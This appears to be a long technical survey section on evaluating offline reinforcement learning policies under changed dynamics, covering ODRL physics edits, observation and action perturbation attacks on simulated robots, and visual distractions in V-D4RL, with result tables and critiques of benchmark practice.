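**In a zero-shot shifted test**, the researcher trains the policy on nominal data, freezes it and runs it in the changed environment. This matches a deployment in which nobody will retrain the policy. The test is also relevant when someone will retrain it, because a policy that performs badly at first may be too dangerous to deploy, as the survey notes. A fixed policy is also preferable in high-stakes uses because engineers would probably have to repeat an expensive safety check after every update. But the result applies only to the tested change. A test at $p = 0.01$ would favour the fast route and would not show what happens at 0.05.

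**Testing a range of changes** gives a broader result, but the researcher has to choose the range and decide how to combine the scores. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes robust learning, which seeks the best result in the worst environment, from generalisation, which seeks the best average. These aims can favour different policies. If $p$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.03, the fast route's average value of 9.28 is higher than the safe route's, but its worst-case value of 8.59 is lower.

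The limits of the range matter just as much. If $p$ goes up to 0.02, the fast route wins with a worst case of 9.04, but if $p$ goes up to 0.03, it loses. A researcher who sets the limit after seeing the results can therefore pick the winner, so the range and the scoring rule have to be public beforehand. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) publishes such ranges for six simulated-robot tasks, varying one, two or three physical parameters at a time. In one task, a humanoid robot has to stand up with a torso mass anywhere from 0.1 to 16.

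The researcher should also report whether the learner knew the range. If it did, the objection about missing slips is much weaker, because the description of the range supplies what the recordings lack, and the test measures how well the learner uses that description. Zouitine and colleagues compare only methods that sample the whole range during training, leaving out those that interact only with the nominal environment. An offline learner can't sample other environments, so their results are not a fair baseline for it.

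Recordings from several environments may also provide this information. Wang and colleagues prove that, given enough environments and good coverage, an offline learner can achieve a near-optimal average return in new environments from the same distribution. However, the learner needs to know which environment each recording came from. Without these labels, the pooled data look as if they came from a single averaged environment, which can be badly misleading. In one example, each of two risky actions appears in the data only in environments where it does well. The learner picks these actions and earns 0 on average, when an action it did not choose would have earned 0.5.

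**A target-data test** instead measures how much the nominal recordings help once some data from the changed environment are available. *ODRL* (2024) is a benchmark of this kind. *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in the worst case, a learner with no information about the shift needs as many samples from the changed environment, up to a constant factor, as it would if it started from scratch, even when the shift is subtle.

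Knowing the minimum size of a shift can reduce the new data needed. Qu and colleagues assume that each state and action either behaves exactly as before or differs by at least a known amount. On the platform, this could mean that edge cells slip either never or at least 5% of the time. Then 59 crossings without a slip, about 12 trips along the fast route, are enough to rule out slipping with 95% confidence. Without this assumption, $p$ could be 0.020 or 0.022, which lie on either side of the point where the ranking flips, and telling them apart would take tens of thousands of crossings. Qu and colleagues' algorithm for shifts with a known minimum size needs no more new data than the best online methods, and often less.

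A high score in a target-data test may come from the target data alone. To show that the nominal recordings helped, the researcher also needs to train a learner on only the target data and compare the scores. The nominal recordings can even make the result worse, which Qu and colleagues call negative transfer.

### Policies that go on learning

None of these designs necessarily rewards a policy for improving after deployment. The position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues that this omission matters. If a policy will keep learning, offline training should give it a good starting point, which the paper calls an adaptive prior. Such a policy remembers what has happened, sometimes tries uncertain actions and corrects its mistakes.

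Ghosh and colleagues developed the underlying argument in 2022. In one example, most recorded drivers take the main road, while a few use a side street that may be quicker. A pessimistic policy always takes the main road, but an adaptive one tries the side street and turns back if traffic is heavy. Ghosh and colleagues prove that in some problems the best policy without memory does far worse than the best adaptive policy.

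A frozen policy can adapt like this within an episode if it has memory, because freezing only fixes its parameters. But a test that erases the memory after each episode can't reward it for using what it learned in the next one, and a test that freezes the parameters can't reward a policy for being easy to retrain. The position paper proposes adding up the returns over $K$ consecutive episodes in each test environment and averaging over environments:

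$$J_{\text{eval}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{environments}}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k\right]$$

Here $G_k$ is the expected return in episode $k$, and the policy may remember earlier episodes.

On the platform, this can reverse the ranking again. Suppose half the test environments are dry and the other half are so wet that each edge cell has a slip probability of 0.5. An adaptive robot takes the fast route until it slips once, then switches to the safe route for good. A cautious robot always takes the safe route. In a single episode, the adaptive robot averages 5.2 and the cautious one 9. Over 20 episodes, the adaptive robot earns 200 in a dry environment and about 171 in a wet one, so it averages 185.5, compared with 180 for the cautious robot.

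The position paper limits its argument to policies that will keep improving through interaction, and it acknowledges that conservative training suits the safety requirements of high-stakes settings. The adaptive robot falls off the platform on nearly half of its first trips. If a fall destroys the robot, it has no later episodes in which to recover the loss, so the return in the first episode matters more than the total over 20.

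## Changing the physics of the test environment

MuJoCo, the physics engine behind D4RL's walking robots, loads each robot and its surroundings from a text file that lists the sizes of the body parts, the limits of the joints, the friction of the surfaces and global settings such as gravity. Editing a copy of this file and loading it in place of the original produces a new transition function $P'$. An existing policy can run in the changed environment without modification because the state and action spaces are the same. A HalfCheetah policy, for example, still receives 17 numbers describing the robot's state and returns six motor commands.

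### Editing the model file

The benchmark *ODRL* halves gravity for HalfCheetah with this line:

```xml
<option gravity="0 0 -4.905" timestep="0.01"/>
```

The three gravity values are accelerations along the x, y and z axes in metres per second squared, and the nominal z value is −9.81. The time step, which sets how often the engine recalculates the physics, stays the same. Some of the robots' files contain no gravity entry, so ODRL adds one. A script that only replaces an existing value would leave these robots in normal gravity, and the researcher would repeat the nominal test without noticing.

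A robot that leaves the ground with upward speed $v$ stays in the air for

$$t = \frac{2v}{g}$$

At half gravity the same hop lasts twice as long, and at five times gravity it lasts a fifth as long. A policy reacts to the robot's state rather than to a clock, so it may cope with a modest change in timing. But at five times gravity the robot also weighs five times as much, and its motors are no stronger.

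Other edits can have side effects or no effect. When two surfaces touch, MuJoCo by default uses the larger of their friction coefficients, so lowering the friction of a robot's foot does nothing if the floor's coefficient is higher. MuJoCo also calculates a body part's mass from its size and density unless the model file specifies a mass. Shortening a leg on the walking robots therefore usually makes it lighter too, so a test of "leg length" doesn't isolate the effect of length.

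### The changes in ODRL

*ODRL* changes the friction, gravity, joint range or body proportions of four simulated walking robots: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. It sets friction or gravity to 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times its nominal value. The joint changes restrict how far a joint can turn, as if it were partly broken, and the body changes resize a limb or the torso. Each robot has two options for which joint to restrict and two for which body part to resize, each at three levels called easy, medium and hard. This makes 20 changed environments per robot (4 + 4 + 6 + 6) and 80 in total.

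The benchmark also includes 24 tasks with Adroit, a simulated hand. The hand performs its four usual tasks with either restricted joints in the index finger and thumb or shortened fingers. The pen, door, ball and hammer stay the same. Another 18 tasks change the layout of a maze.

The level names cover quite different amounts of change:

| Edit | Nominal | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
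| Hopper, range of foot joint | −45° to 45° | −36° to 36° | −22.5° to 22.5° | −9° to 9° |
| Hopper, range of leg joint | −150° to 0° | −120° to 0° | −75° to 0° | −30° to 0° |
| Ant, size of all four legs | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Hopper, size of foot | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Hopper, size of torso | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Adroit, range of index finger and thumb joints | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

An "easy" change to the hand halves the range of its joints, which would count as "medium" for Hopper, so a report that a policy still worked at the easy level is hard to interpret without the actual numbers. The multipliers for gravity and friction are clearer, but they are not symmetrical. The lowest reduces the value tenfold, while the highest increases it fivefold.

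### What the learner receives

ODRL calls the nominal environment the source domain and the changed environment the target domain. The learner can practise in each of them or receive only recordings, which gives four settings. For the walking robots, *ODRL* used these amounts of experience:

| Setting | From the nominal environment | From the changed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Online–online | 1 million steps of practice | 100,000 steps of practice |
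| Offline–online | A D4RL dataset | 100,000 steps of practice |
| Online–offline | 500,000 steps of practice | 5,000 recorded transitions |
| Offline–offline | A D4RL dataset | 5,000 recorded transitions |

Only the offline–offline setting is offline reinforcement learning throughout. The 5,000 transitions, also the limit for the hand, amount to five full-length episodes of 1,000 steps, while a typical D4RL dataset has a million transitions. ODRL's developers kept the number low because existing offline algorithms can learn a good policy from the changed environment's data alone if there is plenty of it, which might make the nominal recordings unnecessary.

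The quality of these transitions matters as well as their number. ODRL provides "random", "medium" and "expert" versions. The medium data for the walking robots comes from a SAC agent trained in the changed environment until it earned roughly a third to a half of an expert's return. The learner therefore trains on data from a fairly competent robot moving under the new physics, which is far more help than a policy gets in a zero-shot shifted test.

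The reference scores also come from the changed environment. A score of 100 on Hopper at double gravity corresponds to the return of an expert trained at double gravity, so it does not represent the same return as a D4RL score of 100.

### Results with data from both environments

*ODRL* concludes that no algorithm is best across all the shifts. The main evidence comes from the online–online setting, where the algorithm with the best results on the walking robots failed on the hand. Even an ordinary SAC agent that treated the two environments as one did well on many tasks.

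The offline–offline experiments cover fewer tasks. ODRL tested four algorithms on Ant with two levels of friction and on Walker2d with two levels of restriction in the foot joint. Better data did not reliably produce better policies. With five times the usual friction, two of the algorithms did worse on Ant when given expert data. Random data from the changed environment led to poor results. On some tasks, two standard offline algorithms trained on the merged data beat two designed for changed dynamics. All the algorithms mostly ran with a single set of hyperparameters, which may explain some of the low scores.

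*MOBODY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an algorithm of the same name and compares eight algorithms on ODRL's 32 gravity and friction tasks in the offline–offline setting. The comparison used a million medium-quality transitions from the nominal environment and 5,000 from the changed one, with three random seeds. The table shows five of the algorithms on seven of the tasks. MOPO, the model-based method from the jumping experiments, and TD3+BC, a standard offline algorithm with a behavioural cloning term, both learned from the merged data. REAG, SRPO and MOBODY are designed for changed dynamics.

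| Task | MOPO | TD3+BC | REAG | SRPO | MOBODY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, gravity × 0.1 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 16.1 | 32.9 | 14.2 |
| HalfCheetah, gravity × 5 | 57.8 | 73.8 | 71.3 | −2.3 | 83.1 |
| HalfCheetah, friction × 0.5 | 55.0 | 49.4 | 66.5 | 109.2 | 69.5 |
| Walker2d, friction × 0.5 | 60.8 | 45.0 | 78.6 | −0.2 | 77.0 |
| Walker2d, gravity × 5 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 46.1 |
| Hopper, gravity × 0.5 | 23.9 | 23.0 | 36.4 | 67.1 | 33.6 |
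| Hopper, gravity × 5 | 7.8 | 9.1 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Average over all 32 tasks | 27.9 | 24.3 | 30.8 | 20.2 | 44.6 |

At half friction, SRPO has the highest score of all on HalfCheetah but scores below zero on Walker2d. Testing only one shift can therefore be misleading, because whether a researcher chose SRPO would depend on which one they tested.

MOBODY has the highest score on 22 of the 32 tasks, but Guo and colleagues developed it themselves. Without MOBODY, each of the other seven algorithms leads on at least one task, and none leads on more than seven. Many of these leads are smaller than the variation between seeds. Even MOBODY's score of 46.1 on Walker2d at five times gravity has a standard deviation of about 21.

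The seven other algorithms probably did worse on average in the changed environment than the policy that recorded the 5,000 transitions. If that policy earned a third to a half of the expert's return, its normalised score would be very roughly 33 to 50, while the algorithms average between 20 and 31. The five recorded episodes may be too few to imitate the policy well. The million nominal transitions may also have biased the learned policies towards a gait that no longer works, which would be negative transfer.

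How far gravity or friction is from its normal value is a poor guide to how difficult a test is. On HalfCheetah, TD3+BC scored 6.9 at a tenth of normal gravity and 73.8 at five times normal gravity. On Ant, seven of the eight algorithms scored between 49 and 59 at a tenth of normal friction, while seven scored below 14 at five times normal friction. The scoring may explain part of these differences, because each setting has its own expert.

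*ODRL* also finds no consistent relationship between scores in the nominal and changed environments on the two tasks where it compares them. On Ant at half friction, one algorithm did well in the changed environment and poorly in the nominal one, while two others did the opposite. These agents had learned from both environments, so the result does not directly concern policies trained only on nominal recordings, but it is still a reason not to use the nominal score as a substitute for the score in the changed environment.

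### Running a frozen policy under changed physics

A zero-shot test is simpler to run because it needs no data from the changed environment. The researcher runs the frozen policy at several settings, such as each of ODRL's gravity levels, and uses the nominal setting as a baseline.

The design is older than ODRL. Panaganti and colleagues tested policies on perturbed versions of Hopper in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (2022), which introduced robust fitted Q-iteration. This algorithm learns from data recorded in the unperturbed environment but aims for the best return in the worst of a set of possible environments.

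Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, apply a similar test to policies trained on two datasets. They reverse ODRL's arrangement by making the ordinary robot the target and taking the extra recordings from a robot with altered joints or body parts. They argue that a learner that copes with this mismatch during training may still fail if the target robot changes later, for example because its parts wear out.

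In a preliminary experiment, Qiao and colleagues used an existing algorithm, IGDF, to train a Hopper policy on D4RL's full expert dataset for the ordinary robot and a million expert transitions from a Hopper with a restricted joint. They then tested the policy on the ordinary robot and at ODRL's three levels of joint restriction. Its score was 40.9% lower at the medium level than on the ordinary robot, and 72.4% lower at the hard level. When they repeated the training with only a tenth of the ordinary robot's data, the drops were larger at every level.

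Qiao and colleagues attribute the greater losses to overfitting, because a small dataset represents the dynamics inexactly. Another possible explanation is that a smaller dataset contains fewer states from which the robot recovers its balance. The results are consistent with both explanations, and they come from only one robot and one algorithm.

They then tested their own algorithm, DROCO, against two existing methods, IGDF and OTDF. All three had learned from expert recordings of an ordinary HalfCheetah and of one with restricted joints. The researchers froze the policies and changed the ordinary robot in three ways. Two were the joint and body changes from ODRL. In the third, an adversarial change, the tester replaced each next state with the nearby state that had the lowest estimated value.

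| Change at test time | Loss, DROCO | Loss, OTDF | Loss, IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joints, easy level | 19.3% | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Body, easy level | 42.1% | 62.4% | 78.9% |
| Adversarial, largest size tested | 37.9% | 73.6% | 84.0% |

DROCO lost the least in each case, but a loss of 42.1% is large for a change at the easy level, which for most of ODRL's walking robots means a change of about 20%. Qiao and colleagues suggest that DROCO handled the joint change better because the training data already included a robot with restricted joints but none with altered body parts. That overlap with the training data also means that the joint test is not strictly zero-shot, though the body test comes closer.

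The changes also reversed the ranking of OTDF and DROCO. On the ordinary HalfCheetah, OTDF scored 79.6 and DROCO 67.4. With the easy joint change, DROCO scored 54.4, while OTDF lost more than half its score and fell below 40. With the easy body change, the percentages imply scores of about 39 for DROCO and 30 for OTDF. This is the same kind of reversal as in the example of the two routes, though the evidence comes from one robot and one pair of datasets.

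### What recent papers have in common

According to *ODRL*, researchers often built their own modified environments before its benchmark existed, so their results were hard to compare. Recent papers mostly take their changes from ODRL but differ in which changes they use and which robot they alter.

| | Guo and colleagues | Xia and colleagues | Qiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to walking robots | Gravity, friction, joints, bodies | Gravity, friction, bodies | Joints, bodies |
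| Main test takes place on | The changed robot | The changed robot | The ordinary robot |
| Data from the test environment | 5,000 transitions | 5,000 transitions | D4RL recordings |
| Random seeds | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The 5,000 transitions and the four multipliers for gravity and friction are now a common standard for tests on the changed robot. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses the same 32 tasks as Guo and colleagues. Its algorithm, LoDADA, averages 37.7, compared with 32.7 for the best of the six other methods tested. The comparison does not include MOBODY, whose published average on these tasks is 44.6. LoDADA scores higher than MOBODY on some tasks, such as Ant at double friction (62.3 against 47.4), so no algorithm in the two papers is best on all 32 tasks.

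The two sets of results are not independent. Yang and Xu worked on both papers, and many of the scores for the comparison methods match to the second decimal place, including the standard deviations, although one paper reports three seeds and the other five. The names of two methods, IQL and DARA, also appear to be swapped between the papers. On Walker2d at double friction, Guo and colleagues report 65.40 for IQL and 72.91 for DARA, while Xia and colleagues report the reverse. The same swap occurs on about half of the 32 tasks. Neither table is a good basis for ranking these two methods until someone reruns the experiments.

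The amount of target data still varies between studies. Guo and colleagues note that the ratio of nominal to target data can range from 10 to 200, and ODRL's standard is at the upper end. In their preliminary experiment on Hopper, Qiao and colleagues used about equal amounts of the two, then a ratio of about ten to one. Xia and colleagues removed some of the target data to test how much it matters. LoDADA's results were fairly stable with half of the 5,000 transitions and fell more noticeably when only 10% to 20% remained. Scores from studies with different amounts of target data therefore measure performance on different problems, even if the change in each study is labeled "gravity × 2".

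Researchers also use "perturbation" for changes that are not made to the simulator. In another experiment, Xia and colleagues divided the states in D4RL's recordings into 15 regions and added random noise to them, more in some regions than in others. They trained policies on these noisy recordings and a small set of clean ones, then tested them in the ordinary simulator. LoDADA's total score was 29.3% higher than the next best method's. This experiment shows how well an algorithm copes with unreliable recordings, but $P$ was the same at test time as in the original data. Qiao and colleagues also obtained their main scores with the ordinary robot, and changed it after training only in additional tests.

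### Common errors

Results that use target data are easy to mistake for zero-shot results, because the tables look the same. MOBODY scored 83.1 on HalfCheetah at five times normal gravity, but its training data included 5,000 transitions from a robot that had already learned to run under those conditions. The score therefore doesn't show that a policy trained only in normal gravity can handle five times as much.

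The main gravity and friction tables of Guo and colleagues and Xia and colleagues also leave out two useful comparisons: a policy trained only on the nominal recordings, which would give the zero-shot result, and one trained only on the 5,000 target transitions. Even a behavioural clone of the target data would be informative, because many of the reported scores are lower than the policy that recorded that data probably achieved.

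Some settings are so hard that the scores barely distinguish the algorithms. On Hopper at five times gravity, all the scores in the two tables are between 7 and 10. A one-point difference there is almost no evidence of which algorithm is better, and including the task in an average only lowers every algorithm's score by a similar amount. The low scores do not prove that the task is impossible, since the expert reference and the medium data suggest that an agent trained in the changed environment can do much better.

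A researcher can test whether a setting is solvable by training an online agent in it. Success shows that the task is possible, but failure may be due to the algorithm. For example, SAC learned nothing useful on ODRL's altered hands after five million steps, but an algorithm that could also use the ordinary hand did learn, and *ODRL* used that algorithm to record the data.

The rules for ending an episode can also make a setting unsolvable. The simulator treats Hopper and Walker2d as having fallen when their bodies are below a height limit. If an edit shortens the legs so much that the robot starts below this limit, every episode ends almost at once, whatever the policy does. The researcher would then have to adjust the limit and report that change.

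**Other settings are too mild to test robustness.** ODRL's easy change to Hopper's foot limits the joint to 36 degrees in each direction instead of 45. If a policy never bends the foot beyond 36 degrees, the change has no effect on it, and a perfect result is not evidence of robustness. Recording the joint angles during a nominal run is enough to check this. Even in a hard ODRL task, where Ant's ankles can turn through only 8 degrees instead of 40, almost all the algorithms did well when they could practise on the ordinary robot and had recordings from the altered one. Ant may be able to walk mainly with its hips.

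The nominal score should come from running the unedited model file in the same installation as the changed settings, not from an older paper. ODRL's experiments used mujoco-py 2.1.2.14, the version that robomimic's developers suspected of altering some HalfCheetah results.

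## Changing what the policy observes and what the robot executes

At every time step, the simulator sends the policy an observation, and the policy sends back an action. A few lines of code between the two can alter either signal without changing the robot's model file, which sets gravity, friction and body proportions. Altering the observation simulates a noisy sensor or an unfamiliar camera image, and altering the action simulates a worn motor.

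Altering the observation changes only $O$. The robot's true position still determines its next position, its reward and whether it has fallen. Altering the action counts as a change in $P$, although the physics engine is unchanged.

### Random noise and two attacks

In D4RL's walking tasks, the policy normally receives the state $s$ itself. The usual test replaces it with a false state $\hat s$ from a small box around the true one:

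$$B(s,\epsilon) = \{\hat s : |\hat s_i - s_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every reading } i\}$$

A joint angle and a joint velocity have different units, so Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *RORL*, first rescaled every reading to a standard deviation of 1. An $\epsilon$ of 0.1 then allows each reading to be wrong by up to a tenth of its standard deviation. They chose the false state in three ways:

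| Name | Choice of $\hat s$ within the box | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A uniform draw | Nothing |
| Action difference | The state that maximises $D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$ | A policy |
| Min Q | The state that minimises $Q\big(s, \pi(\hat s)\big)$ | A policy and a value function |

$D$ measures how much two distributions over actions differ. In the min-Q attack, the first argument of $Q$ is the true state, because the false reading changes the robot's action but not its current state. This makes the attack more selective than the action-difference attack, which looks for a large change in the action even if the new action would do just as well.

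All three choose a new false state at every step, so random errors tend to cancel out over time. A tilt sensor that has slipped by two degrees, however, is wrong in the same direction throughout the episode. Testing for that fault would require adding a constant to one reading.

### How hard the attack searches

Checking every false state in the box is impossible, so both attacks only approximate the most harmful one. The simpler attack draws 50 candidates at random and keeps the most harmful. The other, which Yang and colleagues call "mixed-order", starts from 20 random points, takes ten gradient steps of size $\epsilon/10$ from each, and moves any point that leaves the box back to the box's edge. It reduced performance more than the simpler attack did.

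Random sampling is a weak way to find the worst false state, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose all 17 of HalfCheetah's readings matter equally and their effects add up. The worst false state moves every reading to its limit in the harmful direction. A random candidate moves some readings in the harmful direction and others the opposite way, and the best of 50 has on average only about a third of the worst possible effect. A policy that withstands 50 candidates at $\epsilon = 0.3$ may still fail against a better search at the same $\epsilon$, so a report of severity should include the search method.

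### Whose value function guides the attack

Yang and colleagues gave the attack access to the tested agent's own policy and value function. This can make the test too easy, because the min-Q attack is only as good as the value function that guides it. Suppose the attack can choose between two false readings, and the policy would go on to score 90 after the first and 20 after the second. With an accurate value function, the attack selects the second. If the agent's own value function wrongly estimates 60 for the first and 70 for the second, the attack selects the first, and the policy scores 90 and looks robust only because its value function is inaccurate.

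Offline value functions are especially likely to cause this problem, because a pessimistic one gives low values to actions missing from the dataset, whether or not they would hurt the robot. The attack may then push the policy towards unusual but harmless actions and miss a common action that would make the robot fall.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, guided their attack with a separate policy, $\mu$, which they had trained with implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline method. At each step, they drew 50 candidates and kept the one that maximised

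$$\lVert \mu(s) - \mu(\hat s) \rVert^2$$

The tests used $\epsilon$ values of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and did not include a min-Q attack. An outside policy, in this case IQL, can be used to attack every method in the same way, including those without a value function. But the false reading that most changes the IQL policy's action may barely change another policy's, so this attack probably favours policies that are unlike IQL.

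Both papers call their test "action diff", but their scores at $\epsilon = 0.3$ are not comparable. For a stricter test, a researcher can run each policy against several attacks, some guided by the policy's own networks and some by shared ones, and report the lowest score.

### What the attacks did to offline policies

Yang and colleagues began with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used pessimistic algorithm that lowers the estimated values of unrecorded actions. They trained it on the Walker2d medium dataset and attacked it with $\epsilon$ between 0 and 0.15. Even very small perturbations reduced its performance significantly. The learned values changed sharply between neighbouring states, and training the networks to produce smoother outputs made the policy much more robust. This is evidence that pessimism alone does not make a policy cautious in unfamiliar situations.

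The paper's algorithm, also called RORL, applies pessimism to states near the recorded ones as well as to unrecorded actions. It trains ten value networks and adds three terms to the usual objective. Two of them discourage the policy's actions and the estimated values from changing when the state changes slightly. The third lowers the estimated value of a nearby, unrecorded state when the ten networks' estimates for it differ.

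Yang and colleagues compared RORL with EDAC and SAC-10, two methods that also use several value networks, on the medium datasets for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. They used $\epsilon$ values up to 0.3 and four random seeds. RORL was the most robust overall. Random noise had little effect on these methods, so a test with random noise alone would not have shown most of the difference. When the researchers removed one term at a time on Walker2d, performance fell most without the penalty on nearby states. The smoother policy mattered mainly above $\epsilon = 0.2$.

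RORL had an advantage because it trained against false states from the same kind of box that the test used. The training boxes were smaller, with sizes from 0.01 to 0.07, but RORL's designers knew what form the shift would take.

The nominal scores and the attack results also come from different policies. For the benchmark without attacks, Yang and colleagues trained RORL with boxes of 0.001 to 0.01, and it averaged 85.7 over 15 datasets. That average does not show how the more robust versions score on clean observations. The comparison with SAC-10 on Hopper is also uninformative, because SAC-10 scored only 0.8 on the medium dataset without any attack, so an attack could hardly lower its score.

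The same problem affects the test by Xu and colleagues, who added random errors to 30% of the states, actions and rewards in the recordings, trained policies on them, and then perturbed the policies' observations. Their method, Robust Decision Transformer, builds on Decision Transformer, a sequence model that predicts the next action from recent states and actions and a target for the remaining total reward.

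Robust Decision Transformer remained stable even at $\epsilon = 0.5$, while the ordinary Decision Transformer and a robust version of IQL lost much of their performance. RORL failed on these tasks, but Xu and colleagues attribute this to the damaged data, so the failure is little evidence of how RORL responds to observation noise. They found the clearest gains on the kitchen and simulated hand tasks, and left improvements on the walking robots to future work. Their results therefore do not show which method is better on the robots that Yang and colleagues tested.

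### Changing the camera image

When a policy acts on images, its observations can change greatly while the robot's situation stays the same. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022) introduced V-D4RL, a benchmark of D4RL-style image datasets, in *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations*. They recorded agents that acted on joint angles and velocities, and stored simulated camera images. A V-D4RL score is the return (at most 1,000) divided by ten, which differs from D4RL's normalised score.

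Lu and colleagues changed the images by rendering visual distractions, such as different colours and backgrounds, on top of the existing recordings. The robot's movements and rewards stayed the same, so only $O$ changed. The distractions come in three levels of severity.

They tested two algorithms. Offline DV2 learns a model that compresses each image into a short internal description and predicts how that description will change. DrQ+BC learns values and actions without such a model and adds a behavioural cloning term. When the recordings contained only clean images, the scores were:

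| Algorithm and task | Clean | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DV2, walking robot, random data | 28.7 | 20.0 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| DrQ+BC, running robot, medium-expert data | 79.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

On the running robot, random actions earn about 0.7, so even the mildest distraction reduced DrQ+BC to roughly random performance. Offline DV2 kept 70% of its score at the low distraction level and 37% at the high level. But the two algorithms worked on different robots with different data, so the comparison does not show that learning a model caused the difference.

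Lu and colleagues looked for the cause by converting Offline DV2's internal representations back into images. Under an unfamiliar distraction, the reconstructed background was often wrong, but the robot's pose, which is what the policy needs, was right. When the model was trained on two distractions and tested on a third, the reconstruction switched between the two familiar backgrounds partway through the episode, and the reconstructed pose was wrong.

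Training DrQ+BC on more varied recordings did not solve the problem. When half of its recordings had a low-level distraction, it scored 82.2 under that distraction but only 8.5 under a new one of the same severity, so it had learned to handle a second background without learning to ignore backgrounds in general.

V-D4RL also includes a test in which the robot's body changes. This alters the physics, but unlike a change in gravity, it is visible in the images the policy receives. Lu and colleagues made eight versions of each robot, labelled A to H in order of leg length for the walker and torso length for the runner. They trained on equal shares of data from B, C, F and G. The lengths of D and E fall within the range of the training bodies, between C and F, and those of A and H fall outside it.

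| Algorithm and data | Robot | Training bodies | Bodies in between | Bodies beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ+BC, medium-expert | Walker | 90.8 | 91.4 | 65.1 |
| DrQ+BC, medium-expert | Runner | 71.6 | 65.1 | 43.2 |
| Behavioural cloning, medium-expert | Walker | 61.2 | 61.4 | 47.2 |
| Behavioural cloning, medium-expert | Runner | 69.7 | 61.3 | 39.6 |
| Offline DV2, random | Walker | 24.4 | 25.3 | 24.9 |
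| Offline DV2, random | Runner | 31.6 | 31.1 | 31.1 |

DrQ+BC lost little or nothing on the bodies in between, but it lost 28% of its score on the extreme walkers and 40% on the extreme runners. Offline DV2 lost almost nothing on any of them. DrQ+BC's worst score in the table, 43.2, is still higher than Offline DV2's best. A policy that barely moves loses little when its torso is longer, so the percentage lost is misleading without the score itself.

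Lu and colleagues also trained Offline DV2 on medium-expert data and reported no deterioration on new bodies. Their walker results don't quite support this, since the score fell from 23.2 to 16.5 on the bodies in between and to 19.8 on the bodies beyond.

### Changing the executed action

Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, altered the commands on their way to the motors of Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. The robot executed

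$$a'_t = a_t + \delta \odot a_t$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each motor's command by that motor's own entry in $\delta$. An entry of −0.3 means that the motor delivers 70% of the commanded torque, and an entry of 0.3 means 130%. The fault $\delta$ stays fixed for the whole episode, so it resembles a worn or badly calibrated motor more than electrical noise. Ayabe and colleagues limited each entry to between −0.3 and 0.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah, and mostly to between −0.5 and 0.5 for Ant.

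In the random condition, they drew a new fault for each episode. In the adversarial condition, they searched for the worst fault with differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidates by combining them:

1. Draw a population of random faults: 45 for Hopper, 90 for HalfCheetah and 120 for Ant.
2. Run the frozen policy with each fault and average its return over many episodes.
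3. For each fault, build a mutant $v = \delta_{\text{best}} + F(\delta_1 - \delta_2)$, where $\delta_{\text{best}}$ is the most harmful fault so far, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are two others, and $F$ is a random number between 0.5 and 1.
4. Take each entry from the mutant with probability 0.7 and otherwise from the old fault (at least one entry always comes from the mutant), and clip the result to the allowed range.
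5. Keep the new fault if the policy's return with it is no higher than with the old one.

On Hopper, the search tries 1,350 new faults over 30 generations. It uses measured returns, so unlike the min-Q attack, it does not depend on an accurate value function. But it needs many episodes and produces a different fault for each policy.

A reimplementation of the test should apply the altered action to the physics as well as to the reward. One line of the published algorithm samples the next state using the unaltered action, but this conflicts with the paper's text and cannot explain the results. In Hopper, the action directly affects the reward only through a tiny penalty for large actions, so the return could hardly fall from 3,597 to 424 unless the altered actions changed how the robot moved.

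### Offline policies against online ones

Ayabe and colleagues trained three offline methods on D4RL data: TD3+BC, IQL and batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. They compared them with three online methods, PPO, SAC and TD3, and tested each policy for 1,000 episodes per condition. The table gives average raw returns for each group of three methods, and the last column shows how much of the normal return remained under the evolved fault.

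| Robot | Training | Normal | Random fault | Evolved fault | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 | 14% |
| Hopper | Offline, expert data | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 | 15% |
| Hopper | Offline, medium-expert | 2,289 | 1,359 | 462 | 20% |
| Hopper | Offline, medium | 1,733 | 1,389 | 649 | 37% |
| HalfCheetah | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 | 58% |
| HalfCheetah | Offline, expert data | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 | 6% |
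| HalfCheetah | Offline, medium-expert | 9,756 | 7,439 | 1,817 | 19% |
| HalfCheetah | Offline, medium | 5,536 | 5,103 | 3,281 | 59% |
| Ant | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 | 25% |
| Ant | Offline, expert data | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 | Below 0 |
| Ant | Offline, medium-expert | 4,323 | 3,483 | 1,459 | 34% |
| Ant | Offline, medium | 3,980 | 3,247 | 1,711 | 43% |

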